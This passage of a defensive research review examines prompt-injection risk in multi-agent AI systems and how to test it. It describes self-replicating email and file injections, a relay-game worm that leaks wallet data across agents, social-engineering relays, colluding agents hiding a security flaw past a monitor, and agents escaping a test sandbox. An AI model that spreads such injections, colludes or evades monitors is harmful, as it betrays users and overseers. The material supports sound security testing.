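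The 63% figure measures transmission from an agent that is already infected. It may be higher than the success rate of one message, because the procedure lets the infected agent make several attempts and send persuasive follow-ups if the target hesitates. The paper nonetheless describes the infection as starting from a single message.

### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* on September 25, 2026. It had found the injections in June, while using GPT-Red in the adversarial training of GPT-5.6, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The attacker had to get an agent both to do something harmful and to copy the injection into an output that others could read, such as an email, a file or a code comment.

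*Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) describes three attacks. In the simplest, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the same instructions. In another, a dataset contained a fake system warning. The agent, which was supposed to make a spreadsheet, deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. The third attack got an agent to remove a security check from a script that builds software.

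OpenAI also describes a "multi-hop" attack in Slack, where the hops were between messages, not agents. One agent followed a trail of messages that gradually led it away from the user's task. It sent some tokens that employees use to thank each other and reposted the injection. Cross (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the published examples all show one agent copying an injection, and none shows a chain of agents.

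OpenAI's examples don't test whether the recipient's agent would obey instructions in the quoted part of a reply, which it must do for the attack to spread. Getting the text into a reply is easier, since many email programs quote the original message automatically. The vulnerable models in the email and file attacks were also research versions of the small GPT-5.4-mini, although the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. It has added self-replication to GPT-Red's goals so that future models' training will include such attacks.

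### More than 100 agents on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes the most realistic tests, which were attacks on an internal Microsoft platform with over 100 agents, each acting for a human user. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5 models. A timer activated them every few minutes, and they could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and transfer money. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of conversation history and reputations based on each other's votes. The report cites earlier work, including *ClawWorm*, apparently a previous title of *AgentWorm*, and *Agents of Chaos*, a live red-teaming exercise that also covered agents' influence on each other.

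In the worm test, the attacker sent one message to one agent, presented as a relay game in which the agent had to look up its user's private wallet data, send it back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. After six hops, the message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then, it had used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' users. The platform had more than 100 agents, but the report shows the worm reaching only six.

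All six agents complied, which is striking, but the sample is small. The result is compatible with a chance of compliance as low as 61% per agent, at which all six would still comply about 5% of the time ($0.61^6 \approx 0.05$). The later laps suggest the true rate was higher, though they involved the same agents. Microsoft Research doesn't say which models the agents used. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so $R$ could not exceed 1. A message that asked each agent to contact two others might have spread much faster.

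In a second attack, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to vote for the post and add invented support. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which made up further evidence. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The pile-on was a little narrower than it looks from these totals, since the agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments, more than a third. The other 41 wrote fewer than five each on average, and the attacker had nudged some of them.

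Two other attacks exploited the way agents check information and help each other. In one, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, which contacted victims about the same invented audit and named each other as references. Some victims checked with these references, took their agreement as confirmation and disclosed details of private conversations. One even added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. In the other attack, the attacker asked an agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" to a second agent and report back. The first agent turned this curt request into a friendly questionnaire and, over five messages, got the second agent to reveal its user's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. The victim never saw the attacker's name or wording, so this is a live example of a relay making a request look more legitimate.

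Some agents became more resistant during the tests. One started posting warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its user's data. Another wrote a statement about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later used its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research takes this as a sign that good norms can spread through a network too. That's plausible, but the report doesn't give refusal rates from before and after the statement, and the test had no comparison group that hadn't seen it. An attack success rate measured on a live network may soon be out of date, because the agents can learn from the test.

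### The missing baseline

Microsoft Research says nobody could reproduce any of these attacks by testing agents in isolation. The tests support a loose reading of this claim, since an agent tested alone has no directory of other agents to forward a message to and no forum where it could provoke other agents.

These studies provide almost no evidence about the strict claim because they lack a standalone baseline. Microsoft Research does not report how often an agent on its own gives up the wallet data when sent the relay message. Papadopoulos and colleagues infected the first agent by hand, so they did not measure how often an attack would infect it. Lee and Tiwari's baseline was a different injection into the same multi-agent system. The 63% in *AgentWorm* is for attacks that arrive from an infected agent. OpenAI's examples each involve one agent, but they show only that an agent can copy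 an injection, not how often it does.

Unless we know how often the agents fall for a worm's message when tested alone, its success could have two explanations. The agents might be so easy to fool that each would have fallen for the same message from a stranger, in which case a single-agent test with that message would have given ample warning. Or they might resist strangers but trust each other, and then a low single-agent score would have been badly misleading. In Microsoft's worm test, every agent after the first received the message from an agent that had already fallen for it, and we can't tell from the results how much that mattered.

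### Outside the laboratory

All of this evidence comes from simulations, isolated networks or an internal platform. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses in real activity on Moltbook and found several attempts to start one, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. According to Microsoft Research, spam and scams quickly flooded an early social network for agents, but that can happen without agents infecting each other.

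Cross describes two real security failures involving agents, but doesn't report an injection copying itself from one agent to another in either case. In one, flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce product allowed an injection in a web form to hijack agents and steal customer data. The security company Zenity Labs disclosed the flaws in September 2026, after Salesforce had fixed them. In the other, agents from an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they remained active for about four and a half days.

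An outbreak might be hard to recognise. In the onboarding attack, no trace of the attacker remained after the first hop, and only someone with a record of messages across the whole platform could have followed the attack. The lack of a known outbreak also does not mean that operators have protected their systems. *AgentWorm* reports that OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations, and that none of the public configurations in its survey had switched on the controls that would break the infection cycle.

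## Can checks between agents make the system safer than an agent alone?

A handover between agents can also stop an attack. In the three-agent payment system, the planted email has to pass from the email agent to the orchestrator and then to the payment agent, and a designer can add a check at each step.

The email agent might leave the planted instruction out of its report, for example because the report only has fields for a payee, an amount and a due date. A reviewer might open the original email and notice that the sender isn't a known supplier. In the relay tests by Wang and Mannby, access to the source eliminated the final agent's errors. Limited permissions also help, since fooling an email agent that has no payment tool isn't enough to move money. Agents can also sign their messages cryptographically and attach a record of where the content came from (its provenance). The payment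 agent could then check that an order came from the orchestrator and see that the account number came from a stranger's email.

### Where an injection stops

A single success rate doesn't show which of these barriers worked. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique random code in each attack and tracked it through a two-agent pipeline. The first agent read a web page and wrote a summary to shared memory, and the second read the memory and emailed a report. The attacker placed text on the page asking for an extra report to be sent to an outside address.

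The table shows how many runs the code survived at each stage when both agents used the same model:

| Model | Runs | Read by first agent | Written to memory | Read by second agent | Sent in a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

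The Claude agents read the attack in all 40 runs and never copied it into memory. An ordinary benchmark would give the pipeline a 0% attack success rate. That figure is correct, but it does not measure the second agent's resistance, because that agent never saw the attack.

To test the reader separately, Wang paired different models and hid the attack in a PDF. With Haiku writing and GPT-4o-mini reading, the attack never reached memory in three runs. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o-mini copied the attack into memory every time, and Haiku's report contained the code in two of three runs. Wang concludes that Claude's defence works when Claude writes to memory but not when it reads what another agent has written. If so, a developer who put Claude at the end of a pipeline because of its 0% score would get much less protection than expected.

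The evidence for this is weak. Two out of three is compatible with a true rate from 21% to 94%, and Wang calls it a pilot result. The scoring would also count a run as compromised if Haiku quoted the code while warning about it. Wang checked 22 compromised runs by hand and found no such mistakes, but those runs used text rather than PDFs.

Another of the paper's results conflicts with the idea that Claude resists only when writing. When the attack was in memory before the session began, the two Claude models read it and resisted in all 40 runs. The difference may be who wrote the memory. DeepSeek shows a similar pattern in more runs. It ignored attacks planted directly in memory all 24 times, but the attack succeeded all eight times when another DeepSeek agent had copied it there from a web page. The first agent might have sent some of those reports itself, and the scoring would count those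 as successes too. Still, both results fit the earlier evidence that a relay can make an attack more acceptable to the next agent.

Here, too, Claude filtered out an explicit instruction. The same model, Haiku 4.5, passed on false claims from forged records when it was a sub-agent in Claude Code. A summary naturally leaves out an order to email someone, but it is supposed to keep facts, so false ones can get through. In the payment system, an email agent that drops every instruction might still report a fake invoice accurately.

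Wang also tested three defences, separately and together: a keyword filter on memory writes, a second model that checked outgoing queries for attacks, and markers around untrusted text. None stopped the web-page relay with GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek. Wang says the defences failed because they monitored the wrong channel. That makes sense for the second model, since the attack arrived in incoming results. It doesn't explain why the memory filter failed in the web-page relay but stopped every attack in the PDF tests, since both attacks had to pass through the same writing step.

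### A warning about mind viruses

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a much simpler barrier. They added one paragraph to the agent's standing instructions, explaining that some agents carry self-spreading ideas. The paragraph told the agent to treat any request to do something and pass it on as a sign of such an idea, and to refuse it.

Since the existing viruses hardly spread among warned agents, the researchers ran their evolutionary search again with warned agents as the targets. The model writing the new attacks received full transcripts of the failed conversations, which showed that it had to overcome the warning. The search produced more than 150 candidates over 15 generations, and none spread beyond one hop. Most failed to persuade even the first target. Some warned agents even persuaded the infected agent to delete the virus from its own instructions.

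This is better evidence than a test with old attacks, because the attacker adapted to the defence. But the test covered only Claude Haiku 4.5 and only viruses that ask for a specific action. The researchers didn't give the attacking model known jailbreaks, which they suggest might persuade an agent to ignore its standing instructions. They normally tested each candidate in three conversations per hop. A virus that persuaded a warned agent one time in ten would have failed in all three about 73% of the time, so the search could have discarded a few viruses that worked occasionally.

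The warning also targets one feature of the attack, the request to pass it on. The viruses the researchers managed to produce needed an explicit request, because agents stopped spreading them without one. In a few cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to spread the virus. An attack that reaches its goal at the first agent doesn't need such a request. The planted email in the payment system contains a request for money but none to copy the email, so this warning might have no effect on it.

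The test also did not measure how the warning affects ordinary work. Agents in a team often have good reason to relay a request, such as one asking everyone to use a new file format, and a warned agent might refuse those requests too.

### Four defences on fourteen routes

Paul and Nandy combined several barriers in their six-agent system. They report that four defences together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%:

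- Each agent signed its messages and attached their provenance, and recipients set aside anything unsigned.
- A filter at every boundary between agents checked the message's format and length and looked for instructions hidden in data.
- Each agent could use only the tools its role required, and software outside the model enforced this.
- A separate monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication, such as a message to an unexpected recipient.

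The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of attack, starting with a system whose only protection was its prompts:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
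| Monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence worked against every attack. Signing messages did nothing against instructions in tool outputs, because an agent fooled by a document will still sign its own messages. Limiting which tools agents could use stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but an attacker can do plenty of harm with permitted ones, for example by corrupting an analysis that other agents rely on.

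The 4.2% figure doesn't match the table. The 31.2% is an average over the 14 routes, and the same calculation for all four defences gives 3.2%. The error makes the defences look slightly worse than they are, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion.

A bigger problem is that the attacks were adapted to the undefended system but not to the four defences, which exaggerates the improvement. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 attacks for each route, revised the ones that failed until they could get past the agents' prompts, and then kept the set fixed. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

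The result for signed messages is also hard to interpret. In response poisoning, one of the four routes through messages, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output. That agent is the legitimate sender, so its signature should be valid. Yet the average success rate across the four routes fell to 2.8%, so response poisoning succeeded at most 11% of the time, down from 36%. The provenance records may have exposed the attack, or the test messages may have lacked signatures that a real compromised agent would have had.

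The defences slowed the workflow only slightly, adding 225 milliseconds to 4.8 seconds. But the boundary filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a workflow, about 30% of workflows would have at least one false alarm.

Paul and Nandy's results include no baseline for an agent working alone, so they show only that this group was safer against these attacks with the defences than without them.

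### When the checker is compromised

A common objection to adding a reviewer is that it often runs on the same model as the agents it reviews, so shared weaknesses make it less useful, as they do with voting. The reviewer is also a new target for attack, because other agents act on its approval. The sub-agent that repeated a file deletion while verifying another agent's work is an example of both problems.

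Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, examined what happens when the reviewer has already failed. Their system had a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that approved or rejected tasks, and an executor that could change a database of emails. They gave it 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones. Every agent that used a language model used Gemma 4 31B.

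In one attack, a program that approved everything replaced the validator. Without further protection, the executor carried out every unsafe task. Two additions then blocked every unsafe task, even though the validator remained compromised: a signed permission slip for each task, and a separate policy check, written in ordinary code, that looked up whether the requested action was allowed.

In this test, the policy check alone stopped every attack, while signatures alone stopped none because the attacker had the signing key. As the paper puts it, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Signing might still stop an attacker without the key, but the test didn't cover that case.

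The perfect score overstates how well the policy would work in a real company. In the main test, the policy contained the same labels that the researchers used for scoring, so it couldn't be wrong. They got the same result with a handwritten list of permitted actions, but they had also written the tasks, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60. A policy can easily forbid an email agent from deleting records, but it can't as easily stop a payment agent from paying a fraudulent invoice, because the agent is normally allowed to pay invoices. A list of approved payees would help, provided the attacker can't edit it.

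A second attack could have fooled the validator: the researcher retrieved a document claiming that someone had already approved the task. The validator never approved an unsafe task because of this claim, even though it shared a model with the researcher, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee the same mistake. But the claim was conspicuous, and it led the validator to block about half of the safe tasks too. When Safin and colleagues added another agent to remove such claims first, the validator blocked only 7% of safe tasks but approved about three of 72 unsafe ones, which the policy check stopped. The increase from zero to three could be due to chance, but removing an obvious warning sign plausibly makes the next checker less likely to catch an unsafe task.

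### Keeping instructions apart from data

Software can use provenance to identify a sender and also to decide what the next agent may treat as an instruction. CaMeL, a design for protecting a single agent, splits the agent into two models. One writes a program to carry out the user's request, without seeing any untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A malicious email can then affect values in the program, such as the wording of a summary, but it can't add a new step.

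*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that this guarantee can disappear when several protected agents work together. In its example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the data to someone else. The database agent and the orchestrator both handle the instruction safely as data. But the orchestrator then puts the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its plan.

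They also prove that if agents can put tool results into requests to each other, then for at least one user request, untrusted text will shape another agent's plan.

Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The notification agent's planner receives only an instruction to send the supplied content, and the software keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of that instruction. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% when it also protected the handovers between agents. Protecting the handovers stopped only about nine more of the 4,745 attacks, but all of those had worked by turning data into an instruction at a handover.

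The test used a fixed set of attacks, but this defence depends less on recognising them than a filter does. It also makes agents substantially less successful at ordinary work. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, protecting each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and extending the protection across handovers reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

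It also doesn't stop some attacks. If the user has asked the system to pay the morning's bills, the program already includes a payment step, so an attacker who sends a fake invoice only has to supply the account number, which is data. CaMeL can enforce rules about which data may go where, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such rules.

### Below the standalone rate

Suppose an attack succeeds against a standalone agent with probability $p$ and against an unprotected group with probability $u$. If a check misses a fraction $m$ of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and opens no new route, the group's risk becomes $um$. This is below the standalone rate when

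$$m < \frac{p}{u}.$$

A check between agents makes the system safer than a single agent if it stops any attacks that would otherwise succeed, provided the system was no more vulnerable than that agent without the check. If the system was twice as vulnerable, the check must stop more than half of those attacks.

The browser misuse tests in *ORBIT* come closest to showing that checks can make a multi-agent system safer than a single agent. With Qwen3-235B, moving from a single agent to a star raised completed harm from 17% to 36%, so a defence had to let through less than 47% of that harm to make the star safer than the single agent. All four defences that Hagag and colleagues tried did so. A security warning in the prompt cut completed harm to 7%, two kinds of monitoring agent cut it to 9% and 10%, and a separation of models similar to CaMeL's cut it to 9%. With 100 tasks, the difference between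 17% and 10% could be due to chance, but the difference between 17% and 7% probably isn't.

But the 17% is for a standalone agent with no defences, and a developer could give that agent the same warning. If the warning worked equally well for it, the 17% would fall to about 3%, and the group would still be twice as risky as the single agent. Hagag and colleagues also used fixed attacks, which they say probably overstates how well the defences work, and none of the four defences worked against every kind of attack they tried.

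Whether a multi-agent system is safer also depends on which single agent it is compared with. In the web-page relay, a Claude agent that writes the shared memory could protect a weaker model that reads it, making the pair safer than the weaker model alone. But Claude alone resisted every attack in those tests, so the pair would be no safer than Claude alone.

A group is more likely to be safer than an equally well-defended standalone agent when the agents that read untrusted content can't take sensitive actions themselves. Suppose the planted email fools a standalone agent 5% of the time and the email agent just as often. If the orchestrator checks each report against the original invoice and rejects half of the false ones, and the payment agent accepts orders only from the orchestrator, the transfer happens at most 2.5% of the time. This works only if the orchestrator catches some of the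 attacks that fool the email agent. If both run on the same model and the same forgery fools both, the rate stays at 5%.

Other checks only remove risks that the group itself introduced. Signing can at best eliminate the risk of forged messages between agents, which a standalone agent never faced. Extending CaMeL across handovers restores a guarantee that a single CaMeL agent already had. The warning about mind viruses makes transmission less likely, but an agent that falls for the first message can still do whatever its own tools allow. A developer could add all three to the payment system and still lose money to a fake invoice, because that attack needs no forged message between agents, no new step in the plan and no second compromised agent.

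## What would a test have to measure to support a claim about the whole system?

A developer has to attack both the payment system and a standalone agent to find out whether the system's checks bring its risk below the agent's. The two tests need the same attacks, models, tools, permissions and definition of harm. Few published tests meet these conditions. PEAR and TAMAS include no standalone agent, and Naik and colleagues changed the attacker's goal when they added an email agent.

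### A matched comparison for the planted email

Suppose the developer runs the email agent on a small, cheap model and the other two agents on a strong one. A matched comparison would need these versions of the experiment, or arms:

| Arm | Setup | Planted email |
|---|---|---|
| Strong standalone agent | One agent on the strong model, with the inbox and the payment tool | Yes |
| Weak standalone agent | The same agent on the small model | Yes |
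| Deployed system | Email agent on the small model, the others on the strong one | Yes |
| Equal-strength system | All three agents on the strong model | Yes |
| Clean runs | Each of the setups above | No |

The clean runs are needed to show whether each setup can do its job, because a system that never pays any bill would score perfectly against the planted email. They also show which mistakes agents make without an attack, which matters when the attacker's goal is something an agent might do by accident, such as giving a wrong answer.

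Unlike the strong standalone agent, the deployed system divides the work and has a weaker model read the email. The equal-strength system differs from the standalone agent only in dividing the work. The harm in Claude Code disappeared in the equal-strength system, so delegation alone hadn't caused it.

Without testing the weak agent alone, the developer couldn't tell whether the system is safer than the agent that reads its files. Wang and Mannby omitted this comparison from some of their tests. With a forged correction notice in Claude Code, harm rose from 31 of 180 facts when Opus 5 read the files to 128 when it delegated to Haiku 4.5. But they didn't test Haiku alone on that forgery, so we don't know whether its standalone rate would have been a lower bound for the system's.

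The agents' instructions can also differ between arms, as they did in Claude Code. Wang and Mannby removed this difference in their own agent program by giving the sub-agent the standalone agent's prompt word for word. They couldn't do this in Claude Code or Codex, because the orchestrator writes the instructions there. Someone testing a commercial product may have to accept this difference and report it.

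Results also depend on which setup the attacker practised on, because emails refined against the standalone agent will tend to work best there. A counterexample to the strict claim still holds, since that claim concerns a fixed attack. But a developer choosing between two designs should also let an attacker adapt to each, with the same number of attempts.

### Scoring both sides the same way

The measured success rate of attacks can depend heavily on the definition of harm. In their paper on ORBIT, a framework for testing multi-agent systems, Hagag and colleagues give a formula in which an attack succeeds if any agent carries out a harmful action, but their tables count only completed harmful tasks. For Qwen3-235B in a star topology, the success rate is 36% in the table and would be 77% under the formula. For the same model alone, the rates are 17% and 42%. The star is more vulnerable under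 either definition, but comparing its 36% with the single agent's 42% would suggest the opposite.

The same judge should also score all the runs being compared. In ORBIT's browser tests, GPT-4o scored the runs without defences and GPT-4.1 scored the runs with them. Some of the defences' apparent benefit could come from the change of judge, though that change alone probably doesn't explain Qwen's fall from 36% to 10% or less.

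Scoring each agent's actions separately can miss harm that only exists in the combined result. In one of ORBIT's coding tests, two agents secretly worked together to create a security flaw. For example, one moved code into a new function without its safety check, and the other called that function without adding the check back. Neither change was a flaw by itself. A monitor that judged one action at a time cut the success rate of a single corrupted agent from 72% to 12%, but the colluding pair succeeded in 30% of runs with or without the monitor. An equivalent test of the payment system would check the final bank balance as well as each agent's messages.

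### What to report

One success rate for the whole system isn't enough to show a developer what to fix. This table lists more useful measures, with invented results from a test that sends 1,000 different planted emails to the three-agent system:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entry probability, email agent | The false bill gets into 60 of 1,000 reports (6%) |
| Transmission probability, email agent to orchestrator | The orchestrator orders payment in 24 of those 60 cases (40%) |
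| Transmission probability, orchestrator to payment agent | The payment agent pays in 18 of those 24 cases (75%) |
| Agents compromised per entry | One in 36 cases, two in 6, three in 18 (average 1.7) |
| Severity | 18 transfers, of which the bank can reverse 13 |
| Dependence between failures | 20 of the 60 emails also fool the orchestrator when it reads them itself |

The attack succeeds 1.8% of the time overall. An entry probability of 2% followed by two handovers that almost always work would give about the same figure but would call for a different remedy. If the orchestrator could also browse the web, it would need its own entry probability.

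To interpret the figure for dependence, suppose the orchestrator falls for 5% of all the emails when it reads them directly. If its failures were unrelated to the email agent's, about three of the 60 emails would fool it. If 20 do, the two agents probably share a weakness, and running them on less similar models might help. If only three do, yet the orchestrator still accepts 24 of the false bills, something about the relay is making them more convincing, and giving the orchestrator access to the original emails would probably help more.

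The tester should also run each email more than once. Wang and Mannby compared each weak reader's failures with the system's, but repeated runs on the same fact often gave different results. One run per fact may therefore be too few to reveal a real dependence between the two.

### Why rare attacks are expensive to study

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time against the standalone agent and 2% of the time against the system. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of trials needed in each arm is roughly

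$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0099+0.0196}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate would take about 200 trials per arm, while distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% would take about 23,500. ORBIT's browser tests used 100 harmful tasks per arm, and GPT-5.4 completed 3% of them alone, 3% in a star and 0% in a mesh. A test of that size can't show whether the layouts really differ.

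Cost is part of the problem. Wang and Mannby paid about $0.28 for each trial in which an agent searched the files. A 50-run coding test in ORBIT cost $40.76, or about $0.82 per run. At those prices, running 2,300 trials in each of the four attacked arms of the payment test would cost between $2,600 and $7,500. A large company could afford that, but the upper figure is close to the roughly $8,000 that Hagag and colleagues spent on their whole study of about 90 experimental conditions.

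Finding enough different attacks may be harder. If a tester sends 230 emails ten times each, and the correlation between repeats of the same email is 0.5, the 2,300 trials give only about as much precision as 420 independent ones. Sending the same emails to the standalone agent and the system, then comparing the results email by email, can recover some of the lost precision. In the best case, where every email that fools the standalone agent also works on the system, about 800 different emails would be enough to distinguish a 1% attack success rate from a 2% one.

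Scoring errors also matter more when successful attacks are rare. ORBIT's language-model judge agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 100 runs, which is adequate for telling a rate of 17% from one of 36%. But a judge that wrongly marked 1% of harmless runs as successful attacks would make a true rate of 1% look like 2%. For the payment system, a short program that checks for a transfer to the attacker's account would be more reliable.

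### Starting from an agent that is already compromised

Testers need fewer trials if they measure each stage separately. Suppose the attack gets into the system in 1% of attempts and each of the two handovers works half the time, so the complete attack succeeds in 0.25% of attempts. A tester could run 2,000 trials of entry alone, then 200 trials of each handover, starting each handover trial with an agent that has already accepted the false bill. Multiplying the three measured rates gives an estimate of the overall rate, and these 2,400 short trials would be about as precise as 6,700 trials of the complete attack.

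A test that leaves out the probability of an attacker taking over an agent can make a system look far more dangerous than it is. In ORBIT's test of a single corrupted agent, several GPT-5.4 agents fixed bugs in shared code. The researchers rewrote one agent's system prompt to make it also hide a security flaw in its work, and the agent succeeded in 72% of 50 runs. If an outsider could take over such an agent 1% of the time, and the agent then behaved the same way, the whole attack would succeed 0.72% of the time.

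An agent given the attacker's goal in its system prompt may pursue that goal more persistently than one hijacked by an outsider, because a planted file doesn't usually rewrite the system prompt. The mind-virus experiments found a similar gap between agents infected by hand and later carriers. A better method is to save the email agent's state each time an attack gets in and start the handover tests from those saved states. This also limits the handover tests to attacks that get in, which may be unusually persuasive.

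The b3 benchmark, from the UK AI Security Institute and the security companies Check Point and Lakera, takes a similar approach to single agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source “b3” Benchmark to Boost LLM Security for Agents*, it tests individual steps in an agent's work instead of the complete workflow. Its scores would have to be combined in the same way before they could support a claim about a system.

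### A 2025 proposal for measuring cascades

*Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* proposed a benchmark for what it calls agent cascading injection, in which one compromised agent's output compromises the agents that trust it. It starts from a trust graph and gives each connection a penetration probability $p_{i,j}$, the chance that agent $j$ fails to reject a malicious message from agent $i$. If $C$ is the set of compromised agents, then

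$$P(a_j \in C) = 1 - \prod_{i \to j}\bigl(1 - \mathbf{1}\{a_i \in C\}\,p_{i,j}\bigr).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a_i \in C\}$ is 1 if agent $i$ is compromised and 0 otherwise, so agent $j$ stays safe only if it resists every compromised agent it listens to. The formula treats agent $j$'s chances of resisting each one as independent, although the same paper warns that an attacker can make agents fail together.

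The proposed measures include the length of the longest chain of compromises, the share of agents compromised, the blast radius (the number of agents that one attack compromises), the time to detection and the severity of the harm. The amplification factor is another name for the reproduction number. The plan also includes tests of a single agent, to show which failures appear only when agents interact.

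This covers most of what a tester needs, but some of the measures suit large networks better than small systems. In the invented email test, 102 compromises led to 42 further ones, so the amplification factor is about 0.4, far below the threshold for an outbreak, even though the attacker got paid 18 times. The proposal also counts an attack as successful only if it compromises at least two agents, so it wouldn't count one that made a standalone agent send the attacker all of the user's money.

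The share of agents compromised is also a poor way to compare a group with a standalone agent. If the planted email fools a standalone agent, the share is 100%. If it fools only the email agent in the payment system, the share is 33%, whether or not that agent can do any damage. ORBIT's measure of spread has the same problem. It scores each agent 0 for refusing, 0.5 for planning a harmful action and 1 for carrying one out, and averages the scores. Qwen3-235B averaged 0.40 alone and 0.32 in a mesh, even though the mesh completed slightly more harmful tasks.

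The paper also proposes combining the measures into a security score out of 100, with weights still to be chosen. A system that often spreads harmless errors could get the same score as one that occasionally loses a lot of money. The paper leaves building the benchmark as a next step, so the proposal has produced no data.

### ORBIT

ORBIT is open source and built on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. A tester can change the layout, shared memory, models, attack or defences in a configuration file while keeping everything else the same, which makes matched comparisons much easier to run. Hagag and colleagues describe the first release as a work in progress, and the Cooperative AI Foundation will support its development.

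ORBIT's published experiments covered only misuse, collusion and corrupted agents, and they include the matched comparisons of browser misuse. The software also includes indirect prompt injections and a self-replicating attack that spreads through shared code. Because the experiments didn't test either one, they don't provide an entry probability for an outside attacker or a transmission probability for any connection. Some of the clean runs are also very small, with only five ordinary tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone.

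### Guidance from governments and industry

Official guidance increasingly calls for testing multi-agent systems in their own right. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, asks organisations to test both individual agents and multi-agent systems in realistic environments, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA, the government agency responsible, was also developing guidelines for testing agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

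The US government requested evidence on the security of AI agents in a Federal Register notice (2026), partly to help CAISI develop ways to measure it. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate use cases for its planned security controls. These documents recommend or prepare for testing but don't provide attack success rates.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to the American request, scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover 193 threats to multi-agent systems. A framework from the security organisation OWASP scored highest, at 65.3%. The scale seems to run from 1 to 3, so a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. A language model generated the threats, and an expert checked them. The scores reflect what the documents discuss, not whether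 following their guidance stops attacks.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* draws on a year of attacks by the company's red team on deployed systems. It concludes that tests of the model alone won't reveal certain failures, such as an orchestrator accepting a compromised agent's claim to permissions it doesn't have. The red team succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval, for example by wearing reviewers down with requests. A test of the payment system should therefore include the real approval step, with a realistic number of requests, instead of assuming that a person would catch the false bill. Microsoft reports how often its attacks worked in phrases such as "very high frequency", not rates, so its findings can help in designing a test but can't replace one.

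### Claims a tester could defend

Suppose the standalone agent on the strong model pays the attacker in 40 of the 1,000 trials, compared with 18 for the three-agent system. From the standalone test alone, a tester could defend this statement:

> With this model, these tools and these safeguards, the agent paid the attacker in 4% of trials with a fixed set of 1,000 planted emails. A more capable attacker might succeed more often. We haven't tested the agent as part of a larger system, where the rate could be higher or lower.

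The matched comparison supports a stronger claim:

The same emails succeeded in 4.0% of trials against the standalone agent and 1.8% against the three-agent system, a difference of 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 3.7). For these emails, the standalone rate was not a lower bound on the system's rate. We haven't tested other routes into the system, such as its shared files.

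A live test can show that an attack works under real conditions, but it usually supports only a narrow claim about rates. For the worm on Microsoft's internal platform, a defensible version would be:

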